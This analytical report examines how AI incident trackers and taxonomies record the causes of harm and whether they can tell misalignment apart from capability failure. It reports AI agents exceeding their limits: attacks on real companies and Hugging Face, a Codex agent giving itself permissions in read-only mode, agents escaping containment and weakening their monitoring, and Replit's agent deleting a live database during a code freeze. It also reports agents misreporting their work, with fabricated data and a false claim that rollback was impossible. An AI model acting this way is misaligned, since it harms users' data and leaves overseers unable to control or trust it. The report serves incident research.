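The new scheme made it easier to decide which incidents to include in a count of AI harm. In the information and communication sector, 59 of the 82 labelled incidents met CSET's definition, as did 6 of the 15 in education. Researchers can exclude the others, or compare results with and without them. The harm categories are still used after the project's end, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* bases ten of its 13 harm categories on them.

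Comparing two incidents shows the drawback most clearly. The table shows how a coder would probably label them under each edition, assuming no one was supervising either system in real time.

| Field | Delivery robot hits a bus shelter | Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 cause | Robustness | Specification |
| CSETv0 intent | Accident | Accident |
| CSETv0 autonomy | High | High |
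| CSETv1 direct link to the harm | Yes | Yes |
| CSETv1 designed or deployed to do the harm | No | No |
| CSETv1 autonomy | Level 1 | Level 1 |

Only the cause differs, and CSETv1 doesn't record it. CSETv1 would still distinguish these two incidents because it has fields for physical surroundings and for tests run by developers, but those fields describe the setting. If Claude had attacked the company during a customer's ordinary coding task, the record would no longer show a test, although the reason for the attack might be the same.

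### Six mechanisms of harm

In October 2025, CSET returned to the question of how harm happens with *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which identified six recurring mechanisms in the more than 200 incidents CSET had already labelled. Because CSET hadn't chosen those incidents at random, and the AIID had grown by over 50% since the work began, Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against a new random sample of 200 incidents.

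The mechanisms fall into two groups, depending on whether a person intended the harm.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse (intentional) | A user does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan imitate celebrities' voices to spread hate |
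| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | An attacker interferes with a system or gets around its safeguards | Users trick ChatGPT into giving instructions for crimes |
| AI failures (unintentional) | A system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates home care for over 19% of people in a programme |
| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | People working with a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes | Software flags 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declare over half of those tests invalid |
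| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system does harm because of where someone deploys it | Starbucks' scheduling software leaves staff with unpredictable hours |

AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether the harm was by design or the result of misuse, because outsiders usually can't identify the model inside a harmful product. Reports that don't identify the model will seldom show what goal it was pursuing.

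Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a matter of degree, since some developers are negligent and others recklessly ignore harm they could easily foresee. Judging these cases would require knowledge of a company's internal decisions, so Hoffmann treats borderline harm as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. The share of incidents classed as unintentional is partly a result of that rule.

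### Where a goal-directed failure would go

All three intentional mechanisms require a person who wants to do harm. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and no user or outside attacker told them to, so the attack would belong in the unintentional group. "AI failures" is the closest fit, because Hoffmann says the developer, deployer and user generally don't expect such behaviour. A coder might add a failure of oversight, since OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing.

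Hoffmann's examples of AI failures support this reading. They include threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made against users in 2023, along with facial recognition errors and crashes involving driver-assistance software. The threats would get the same label whether they came from a learned aim or from the chatbot losing track of its task.

Some misalignment could end up under integration harm instead. Hoffmann puts Amazon's search and recommendation algorithms there because they promoted vaccine misinformation while showing customers popular and relevant products, as intended. Rudner and Toner treat a very similar problem, social media algorithms that promote extremist content because it keeps people watching, as a specification failure. Such a system may meet its design specification very well and still fall far short of the ideal specification, so whether it is "working" depends on which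 one is used.

The scheme is better suited to Hoffmann's main purpose of working out who should act to prevent each kind of harm. Developers have to fix both a faulty detector and a misaligned agent, so grouping them makes some sense. But Hoffmann also reads the 89 AI failures as a sign that people keep deploying systems for tasks the systems can't yet do reliably. That fits a facial recognition error, but it would be a poor description of agents that broke into Hugging Face because they were good at hacking.

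The sample may also have contained too few goal-directed failures for a separate mechanism to emerge. If a cause is behind 1% of incidents, a random sample of 200 contains two such incidents on average, and has about a 13% chance of containing none (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Hoffmann's study also came out before the agent incidents of 2026.

Hoffmann concludes more broadly that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, citing examples of simple, single-purpose systems that did serious damage. These examples show that a system doesn't need to be advanced to be harmful, but measuring a correlation would also require data on how widely people use each kind of system. Even with that data, a weak overall correlation could hide opposite trends in capability failures and misalignment, and researchers can't check for this while both share a label.

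## The MIT fields for cause, intent and risk type

CSET stopped recording why a system caused harm, but the AIID's third taxonomy, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has three causal fields and a misalignment category for AI systems that pursue their own goals. A language model labels incidents with this taxonomy. By July 2026 the AIID showed these labels for 988 incidents, and at most eight were in the misalignment category.

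### A scheme made for risks

MIT's AI Risk Repository collects risks from AI rather than incidents that have already happened. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe how they built it. The current version covers 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They sort the risks using a causal taxonomy, which covers how each risk arises, and a domain taxonomy, which covers the type of hazard or harm and has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) traces the causal taxonomy to Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme for the ways AI could become dangerous, and notes that MIT's tracker later reused the taxonomy for incidents.

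The table gives the three causal fields, with counts from the AI Incident Database page for the MIT taxonomy.

| Field | What the coder decides | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whether the main cause was a human's decision or action, or an AI system's | AI 699, Human 281, Other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, Intentional 416, Other 12 |
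| Timing | Whether the risk occurred before or after deployment | Post-deployment 958, Pre-deployment 22, Other 8 |

"Other" includes cases where the answer is unclear. Slattery and colleagues coded 21% of risks as "Other" under Entity, about 30% under Intent and 25% under Timing. The model labelled about 1% of incidents "Other" in each field.

Some of that drop makes sense, because "AI may invade people's privacy" could describe a deliberate or an accidental act, whereas a real event involved particular people at a particular time. But press reports often leave intent unclear. CSET's human coders marked intent "Unclear" in 24 of the 100 incidents they labelled with CSETv0. The two sets of incidents differ, but the gap is so large that the model is probably giving a definite answer in many cases that a careful person would leave open.

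Training comes before deployment, but the timing field records when the risk "is presented as occurring", so it may not capture a training-level cause. If a chatbot learns in training to flatter people and harms a user a year later, most coders would choose "Post-deployment". The definition's own example of a pre-deployment risk supports choosing "Pre-deployment" instead, because it is a vulnerability caused by a coding error, which may also do no harm until after release. The model put 958 incidents under "Post-deployment", so it seems to classify them by the date of the harm.

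### Whose goal does Intent refer to?

An outcome is "Intentional" if it was expected "from pursuing a goal", but the definition doesn't specify whose goal. Its example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", which suggests that the goal is the programmer's. But someone who thinks the AI has its own goal could apply the definition to that goal instead.

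The answer affects what each combination of Entity and Intent means.

| Entity and Intent | Events that would fit |
|---|---|
| Human, Intentional | A scammer clones a daughter's voice |
| Human, Unintentional | Staff connect a test to the internet by mistake, or developers reward the wrong behaviour in training |
| AI, Intentional | A sales chatbot deceives customers because its maker programmed it to, or because it learned in training that deception wins sales |
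| AI, Unintentional | A delivery robot fails to detect glass, or an agent competently pursues an aim that its developer never expected |

Misalignment could fall under three of these four combinations, as the sales chatbot that learned to deceive shows. If the coder judges intent by the chatbot's goal, the deception is an expected way of achieving it, so the coder chooses "AI" and "Intentional". If the coder judges intent by the developer's goal, the deception is unexpected, so the coder chooses "AI" and "Unintentional". A coder who blames the developer for rewarding only sales could choose "Human" and "Unintentional", because the definition of Entity counts choosing poor training data as a human cause.

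The combination of "AI" and "Intentional" covers both behaviour that someone designed and behaviour that a system acquired, so searching for it would not isolate misalignment. The two sales chatbots might send customers identical messages. The maker of the programmed one knows about the deception and can remove it by changing the instructions, while the maker of the other may not know about it and would have to change how the chatbot was trained. The learned deception might also appear in tasks unrelated to sales.

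At least 127 incidents combine "AI" with "Intentional", because there are 416 "Intentional" incidents and only 289 labelled "Human" or "Other". At most eight of the 127 can be in the misalignment category. In the remaining 119 or more, the model labelled an AI system as the cause and the outcome as expected, but didn't choose the category for AI pursuing its own goals. Many of these systems were probably doing what their makers or users wanted. A researcher who downloaded every record with both labels to study misalignment would therefore get mostly incidents outside the misalignment category.

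That search could also miss relevant cases. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 503*, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. One of them, Marvin von Hagen, had published the chatbot's rules, and it told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Taken at face value, the threat served the goal of protecting those rules. The classifying model coded the incident "AI" and "Unintentional", which fits Microsoft's point of view. That may well be the better choice, because a chatbot's statement about its priorities is weak evidence of what produced the threat. But the label doesn't show whether the classification took the chatbot's apparent goal into account or was based only on what Microsoft had expected.

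### Subdomains 7.1 and 7.3

The domain taxonomy comes much closer to separating misalignment from capability failure. Domain 7 covers "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", and two of its subdomains match the distinction fairly well:

- **7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.** The description refers to "misaligned behaviors" that people may introduce during development, through reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour in new situations.
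- **7.3, Lack of capability or robustness.** This covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions".

The delivery robot that hit a bus shelter belongs in 7.3, and an agent that rewrites its tests to get a better score belongs in 7.1. So this scheme, unlike CSETv1, has an obvious place for misalignment.

However, the descriptions overlap more than the titles. Subdomain 7.1 covers systems that "act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values", and a robot that breaks a bus shelter has acted in conflict with its designers' goals. Subdomain 7.3 specifically mentions failures in "areas that require moral reasoning", so a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions could go there even if it had learned to please people. A coder who followed the description of 7.1 could put almost any harmful system in it, but following the title would require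 evidence that the system had goals of its own, which news reports rarely contain.

The counts suggest that the model applies subdomain 7.1 only to incidents that fit something like its title. In July 2026, domain 7 held 261 incidents, of which 253 were in 7.3. The other eight were in 7.1 or in the subdomains for dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency and AI welfare. The AIID page lists only the five most common subdomains, so it gives no exact figure for 7.1, but the subdomain had at most eight incidents, less than 1% of those labelled, and possibly none. The counts were the same on an August copy of the page.

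An older copy of the AI Incident Database page shows 270 incidents in domain 7, with 252 in 7.3 and 18 in the other subdomains. Adding incidents can't reduce a count, so at least ten records must have changed labels or left the dataset. A rerun with a newer language model could explain this. The number of incidents that might be in 7.1 fell by more than half while the dataset grew, so small changes in that number aren't a reliable sign of a trend.

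MIT's own tracker covers more incidents than the AIID page but shows a similar pattern. MIT reports that the "overwhelming majority" of incidents in domain 7 are in 7.3. In November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed domain 7 as the second largest, after malicious actors.

### Incidents that could have gone in 7.1

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, from 2016, is a likely candidate for 7.1. OpenAI was studying agents that learn video games by reward, and found that one agent did not play in a way that would complete its game. The incident's title refers to "reward functions", and this kind of behaviour is called "reward hacking".

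Other records are harder to classify. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 38* concerns Elite: Dangerous, a space game whose computer-controlled ships began using extremely powerful weapons after an update in 2016. CSET's coders chose "Specification", their label for behaviour that doesn't match its makers' intentions. The language model chose 7.3, "Lack of capability", with "AI" as the cause and "Unintentional" as the intent. "Lack of capability" fits poorly because the ships were destroying players too easily. But 7.1 isn't clearly better, because news reports attributed the weapons to a bug, and the ships may have been pursuing the aim their designers gave them with weapons they weren't meant to have.

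*Incident 7* in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is about Wikipedia bots that repeatedly undid each other's edits. Each bot may have been doing its own job properly, and the trouble came from their interaction. The AIID shows that the model assigned this incident to subdomain 7.3 too. MIT has since added subdomain 7.6, for risks from interactions between AI systems, which fits much better, but the definitions on the AIID's taxonomy page stop at 7.5. If no subdomain fits an event well, 7.3 is an easy default, because most unwanted behaviour can be described as unreliable performance.

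The model put the Bing threats in a different domain, under 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content". That label reasonably describes what users saw but gives little information about the cause.

### How the model chooses a label

Simon Mylius built the classification tool. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tool collects all the source reports for an incident and sends two requests to a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For the first, the model summarises the incident, identifies the reported harms, and assigns the domain, subdomain and causal labels. For the second, it rates how severe each harm was. The company Arcola AI now runs the tool, which was using Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026.

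The model rates severity using only structured information about the harms. Mylius left out the reports' commentary because it had contributed to mistakes. But the model assigns the causal labels in the first request, which still includes the commentary. If a journalist's opinion can distort a severity rating, a phrase like "went rogue" could also influence a judgement about cause.

The tool stores a short justification for every label and rates its confidence in the analysis of each incident, based on whether the reports contain enough information. The AIID's record for the Bing threats shows the label "Machine-Classified" and five values, with no confidence rating or justification. The tracker's own records are more useful because, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, they include a list of possible causes that the model identified. For an agent that broke an instruction, the list could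 include a lost instruction, wrong permissions and a flawed reward. Researchers could treat these as hypotheses, much like GMF's "potential" labels, but a count of subdomains does not include them.

The classifying model must choose a single category within each taxonomy, although Slattery and colleagues note that a risk can span several domains. This restriction is a particular problem for misalignment, because many of the competing categories describe the harm or the setting. For example, four subdomains each describe part of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company (Incident 1627). A coder could defend 7.1, because Claude carried on after recognising that the target was probably real. Subdomain 7.2, on dangerous capabilities, covers skill at hacking, and 4.2 covers cyberattacks. A coder who thought Claude had misunderstood its permissions might prefer 7.3.

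Requiring coders to choose one cause can also hide a cause that is the second most likely in many incidents. Suppose that, based on the reports, each of 50 incidents has a 60% chance of being a capability failure and a 40% chance of being misalignment. A coder who always picks the more likely cause would record 50 capability failures and no misalignment, even though about 20 of the incidents would be misalignment if the probabilities were right.

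*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a looser rule. It had a language model classify each AIID incident description three times and kept every category that appeared at least twice, so an incident could have two categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has proposed scoring how relevant every category is to each incident, which would preserve a close second choice and suit events with more than one cause.

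### Is misalignment rare, or rarely labelled?

The simplest explanation for the low count is that misalignment has caused very little of the harm that people report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. In an earlier edition of its tracker, the *Risk Classification Overview*, malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents from 2025. Someone can use a voice generator to defraud a family without the system having aims of its own. Many older incidents involve driving software or face recognition, where a detection error is usually a better explanation than a hidden goal.

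The AIID's labels also cover only 988 incidents, although its incident numbers had passed 1,800 by late 2026. Some of the best evidence for misalignment comes from 2026, when AI agents attacked real systems and the agents' developers published investigations. A low count of misalignment among the labelled incidents could therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide to what agents are doing now.

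However, the labels would probably look much the same if misalignment were several times as common. To choose 7.1 with confidence, the model needs evidence of what goal a system was pursuing, and the reports usually contain only what the system did. To choose 7.3, it needs only evidence that the system did something badly. MIT's small 2026 pilot compared the model's labels with those of human reviewers, but the reviewers read the same reports, so agreement between them wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

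In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs make a related criticism. They argue that current incident monitoring isn't effective at detecting scheming in the real world, and propose searching open sources for it directly. Scheming is a narrow kind of misalignment, and reporters are probably especially likely to miss it because it is covert. The argument is weaker for an agent that openly deletes a user's files, since the user will notice, though they may learn only that the files are gone.

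Journalists also miss many incidents of every kind. Atherton told TIME that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Capability failures go unreported too, so these gaps make misalignment look rarer as a share of incidents only if it is missed more often. That seems likely for a chatbot that flatters people who enjoy its company, because they may not notice a problem.

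A few labelling errors could substantially change the number of incidents counted as misalignment. If 4% of the 253 incidents in 7.3 were really misalignment, that would be about ten incidents, more than the ceiling for 7.1. Most of the 253 are probably ordinary failures, but a classifier could label 96% of them correctly and still miss most of the misalignment in the group.

Researchers could check part of this without much work by drawing 60 of the 253 incidents at random and having several people reread the reports, with permission to choose more than one cause or none. If the reviewers found no plausible misalignment in any of the 60, the true share would probably be below 5%, or about 13 incidents. If they found it in ten, many plausible cases would be going unrecorded because of the definitions or the forced choice. The check would still miss any misalignment that the reports don't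 describe.

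## The OECD monitor and other trackers

MIT's language model labels incidents that the AIID's editors have already selected and described. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models instead of editors to select events, summarise them and fill in their fields. None of these fields records the cause. Some newer trackers search for misalignment directly, but they have trouble excluding ordinary mistakes.

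### From news articles to a record

The OECD gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes only events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition, and processes them in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
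2. The same models classify each article separately, this time from its content, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and most other fields from three articles by different outlets. The software picks them by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
4. The software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it.

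The OECD monitor processes about 1,000 events a day. According to the summary table in its methodology, it identifies around ten incidents or hazards from these, although a note beneath the table gives an average of 30.

Picking articles by the outlet's rank can leave out evidence about causes. If a specialist website publishes an agent's full log and three national newspapers publish only the outcome, o3-mini may never be given the log.

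The monitor also stops updating an event before most investigations finish. It adds articles for four days and writes the summary once, when the event enters the monitor. The OECD warns that later articles will probably become a separate event. In July, Anthropic gave an explanation of why Claude had attacked real companies, which it withdrew in September. Under these rules, the July explanation would stay in the original record and the correction might appear as a new event.

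### How three articles settle a label

Suppose a coding agent erases a small company's customer database. One newspaper interviews the owner, and GPT-4o labels its article an incident because the harm has happened. Two other articles mention the case but mostly discuss what such agents might do to banks, so GPT-4o labels them hazards. Every article has equal weight, regardless of whether it contains first-hand evidence. The event is therefore classified as a hazard by two votes to one, even if GPT-4o had first classified it as an incident.

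The classifier gave different labels to two articles in the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), both about research on whether models scheme. It labelled one "Complementary Information" because the article gave context without describing a specific incident or hazard. It labelled the other a hazard because deception by such models could plausibly do harm in finance or healthcare. "Complementary Information" isn't one of the three categories in the published methodology, so the classifier seems to use a longer list.

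These votes determine only whether harm happened or could happen, and no step requires a model to choose a reason for the system's behaviour.

### Where the cause appears in a record

In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* has these entries:

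| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI principles | Safety; privacy and data governance |
| Industries | IT infrastructure and hosting |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers; business |
| Harm types | Economic/property |
| Severity | AI incident |
| AI system task | Content generation |

Some records also have a field for the business function involved, such as "Research and development" in the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025).

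None of these fields records a cause. "Safety" would apply equally to an agent that misread a folder's name and one that knew it had no permission. The system task describes a kind of job, much like GMF's goal labels, and "Content generation" is an odd label for an agent that deleted databases.

The cause appears only in a machine-written paragraph that explains why the event counts as an incident. For GPT-5.6, this paragraph gives the cause as the system's "malfunction and misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". Misinterpreting permissions is a capability failure, even though the paragraph uses the word "misalignment". The record also combines reports from several developers, whose files may have disappeared for different reasons.

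The word "malfunction" probably comes from the OECD's definition, which requires that the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system lead to harm. A flawed training reward would belong under development, but reporters seldom learn about rewards. "Use" is a poor fit when users didn't ask for the deletions, which leaves "malfunction". The classifier made a similar choice in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), where it treated the agents' escape as a sign of malfunction or failed containment. Any of the three words satisfies the definition, so the classifier can apply it without identifying the right one. Counting "malfunction" across rationales would therefore mostly measure how the classifier justifies its labels.

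The OECD's own analysis of the data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, doesn't fill this gap. It groups reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, synthetic media and cyberattacks, and tracks how much coverage each receives.

### The OECD's reporting framework

The OECD has also designed a reporting form that does include a question about cause. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 criteria from the AIID, the monitor and two other OECD schemes, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

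For the system's relation to the incident, submitters can choose as many of these options as apply:

- **Direct cause:** the system is the main reason for the incident "due to a malfunction or erroneous output".
- **Contributing factor:** the system played a secondary role.
- **Failure to act:** the system missed something it should have detected or dealt with.
- **Overreliance and intentional misuse:** a user trusted the system too much or used it to do harm.
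- **Human error:** a developer, operator or user made a mistake.
- **Failure to comply with legal frameworks:** the system worked as intended but broke the law.
- **Other:** the submitter explains.

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to fit into this list. "Direct cause" fits in that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but they hacked competently, which is neither a malfunction nor an erroneous output in the usual sense. The nearest option is a developer's error, under which the system "may function as intended" but mistakes in its development lead to unintended outcomes. That could describe a badly chosen reward, but it also covers capability failures, such as the framework's example of a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data and gets wrong predictions. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a summary for general readers, draws a similarly broad contrast between malicious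 intent and "flawed design".

A well-informed submitter could still describe misalignment in the open text. Optional questions cover whether the incident is linked to the training data, the model or interactions between several AI systems. Another is for listing steps to reproduce the incident, which could be the most useful information, since reruns are the best way to test competing explanations. No question mentions training rewards. Perset and colleagues suggest that separate guidelines could be used to collect information about causes from people with privileged access.

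So far the form has produced no public data on causes. The OECD planned to test it by opening the monitor to submissions. But in December 2026, 21 months after the framework came out, its methodology page still described the submission process as under development.

### AIAAIC and the security databases

The AIAAIC Repository also concentrates on harm. In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues say that it draws on more than 2,000 incidents to map harms that technical schemes often miss, but lacks technical depth. They combined its data with data from the OECD and MIT and classified how people had responded to each incident.

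The response to an incident can hint at its cause. If a company retrains a model with different rewards, it presumably thinks the old ones were at fault. But about 40% of the labels that Popchanovska and colleagues assigned were for responses missing from the taxonomy they started with, such as restricting a product, taking legal action or denying the problem. These responses may not indicate a cause, since a company can, for example, switch off a feature without knowing what went wrong with it.

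Two other schemes come from computer security. The AI Vulnerability Database catalogues weaknesses in AI systems under the headings of security, ethics and performance. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, operates a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents between organisations. The scheme grew out of MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, so it is better suited to cases in which an outsider tricks a model than to those in which a model attacks someone unprompted.

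### Trackers that look for misalignment

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looks for incidents on the social network X rather than in the press. It searches for screenshots of AI conversations and links to them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model kept 183,420 that might be relevant, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of those from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The researchers then merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5, which left 698 incidents.

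To score 5, a post must include a transcript or screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than a mundane one. The model can also flag a post as a mundane error. It rates misalignment and covertness separately, from "none" to "very high", so the Observatory can record an agent that openly disobeyed as misaligned but not covert.

METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, maintains a smaller collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In all 44 cases, an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. It found both in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs.

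Unlike the AIID, METR accepts cases from ordinary tests and excludes only evaluations designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. Eighteen of the cases come from its own capability tests, 24 from public documents (mainly Anthropic's safety reports), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR selected the 18 after a quick review of more than 100 cheating attempts, so the collection is better for studying how agents misbehave than how often they do.

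The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, grades severity instead. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the break-ins of summer 2026 at level 2 on its scale for loss of control. Its list of worrying behaviours includes goal misgeneralisation, which is a claim about what a model learned in training. Such a claim goes beyond the evidence from the investigations, because Anthropic found no definitive root cause and the investigators at OpenAI had agreed not to examine training.

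### What developers disclose

Developers hold most of the evidence that outside trackers lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools. With these, they could tell a problem in the system from a misunderstood request or a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent reads.

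On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a series of public reports, beginning with six cases from the previous six months. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. All six cases happened during training or evaluation, and they included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data.

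OpenAI disclosed four more cases in mid-October. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The delay suggests that having logs doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them in time.

These reports can include misalignment that did no harm, which most databases and laws leave out. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how agents filled a dormant wiki with posts, and concludes that the incident fits none of the EU's reporting categories cleanly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States wouldn't cover such events either.

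Johnston also warned that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". OpenAI decides which cases to investigate and publish, and it could stop. Even OpenAI may not know what caused a case, as when its agents weakened their own monitoring.

The table compares the main schemes.

| Tracker | Source of reports | Who codes | Cause field | Can a coder enter goal-directed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News | Language models | None | Only in the rationale |
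| OECD reporting framework | Submissions (planned) | The submitter | Yes, mandatory | Only in open text |
| AIAAIC | Mostly news | Editors | No detailed technical field | Only in the description |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Transcripts on X | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ratings for misalignment and covertness; a flag for mundane error | Yes |
| METR's collection | Its own tests, developers' reports | METR and Claude Opus 4.7 | Scores for overreach and deception | Yes, every case requires it |
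| OpenAI's reports | Its own records | OpenAI | Written account | Yes |

### The risks of searching for one cause

A specialised search finds events that newspapers would ignore. In one of the Observatory's cases, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running in read-only mode. It acknowledged the restriction in its reasoning, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file. The harm was trivial, but the transcript is evidence that the agent hadn't simply missed the restriction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AIID contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found.

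But people who search for misalignment may see it in doubtful cases. The Observatory lists the deletion of Summer Yue's emails as misalignment and describes the agent as "explicitly ignoring" her commands to stop. That description leaves out Yue's explanation that the agent had lost her original instruction to wait. The Observatory's data also include a case in which a Google coding tool deleted a user's entire drive. The researchers write that the tool "misinterpreted" a request to clear the cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited capability might explain the more severe cases better than scheming does.

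The scoring instructions make this kind of error likely. They define misalignment broadly enough to include a single action that deviates from the user's request, which describes most mistakes. Claude therefore has to filter out mistakes by judging which explanation is more plausible, often from one screenshot. It gave 516 of the 698 incidents a score of 5, the lowest that counts.

Even a very accurate filter can let in many false reports when real ones are rare. Suppose 182,000 of the 183,420 posts describe ordinary mistakes or are irrelevant, and Claude wrongly accepts one in 500 of them. That would produce 364 false reports, or about 41% of the 895 that passed.

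False reports can't easily explain the trend, however. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, while potentially relevant posts rose only 1.7-fold. If Claude had wrongly accepted a constant share of posts, false reports would have grown only 1.7-fold. The rise could still reflect more people using agents, which would increase both misalignment and ordinary accidents. To estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, researchers would also need to know how many times it could have misbehaved and didn't.

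The Observatory's count for July 2026 was over 300, almost double June's. The OECD monitor recorded this news as a single incident in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Anyone combining the two datasets would have to remove that record to avoid counting the same events twice.

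## How the 2025 Replit database deletion was coded

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. Both the AIID and the OECD monitor recorded the event. The customer had been posting about the project, and researchers have since recreated the incident to test its cause, so the labels can be checked against more evidence than usual. Most of that evidence concerns what happened rather than why.

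### The deletion and the recovery

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was trying "vibe coding", in which a user describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

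Lemkin loved Replit at first, but then complained that its agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day" and was covering up bugs with fake data and reports. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates this complaint to 17 July, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates it a day later. Both place it before he reported the deletion.

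On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the whole database during a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved state) was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin reported that rollback had worked after all. He kept using Replit, and on 20 July he wrote that, in their first exchange of the day, the agent had broken the freeze again.

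Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly on 20 July. NDTV quotes him promising Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

The table separates what each party contributed to this account.

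| | What Lemkin saw | What the agent told him | What Replit confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Live data was missing | It had run database commands without permission | Its agent had deleted live data |
| Freeze | The agent kept making changes | It had ignored his instructions | Users were unhappy about code freezes |
| Fake data | Invented data and reports, and false claims about a unit test | No explanation that the press quoted | Only that hallucination is "an ongoing battle" |
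| Rollback | It worked | It was impossible | Backups existed, and the agent lacked the right internal documentation |
| Reason for the deletion | Nothing directly | It had "panicked" | Nothing specific |

The last row has the information that belongs in a cause field, and the agent is the only source for it. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The five reports attached to the AIID record are all news articles, so a coder working from that record wouldn't have Replit's postmortem, even if Replit finished it.

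### "I panicked"

The agent's explanation was that it panicked when its database queries came back empty. It also called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment".

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given the conversation so far. By this point the conversation included an angry customer's messages about a missing database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), the customer had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A contrite confession is a likely reply, because people who have broken something important often write that they panicked. The model could write the same thing without any access to the process that had selected the deletion command.

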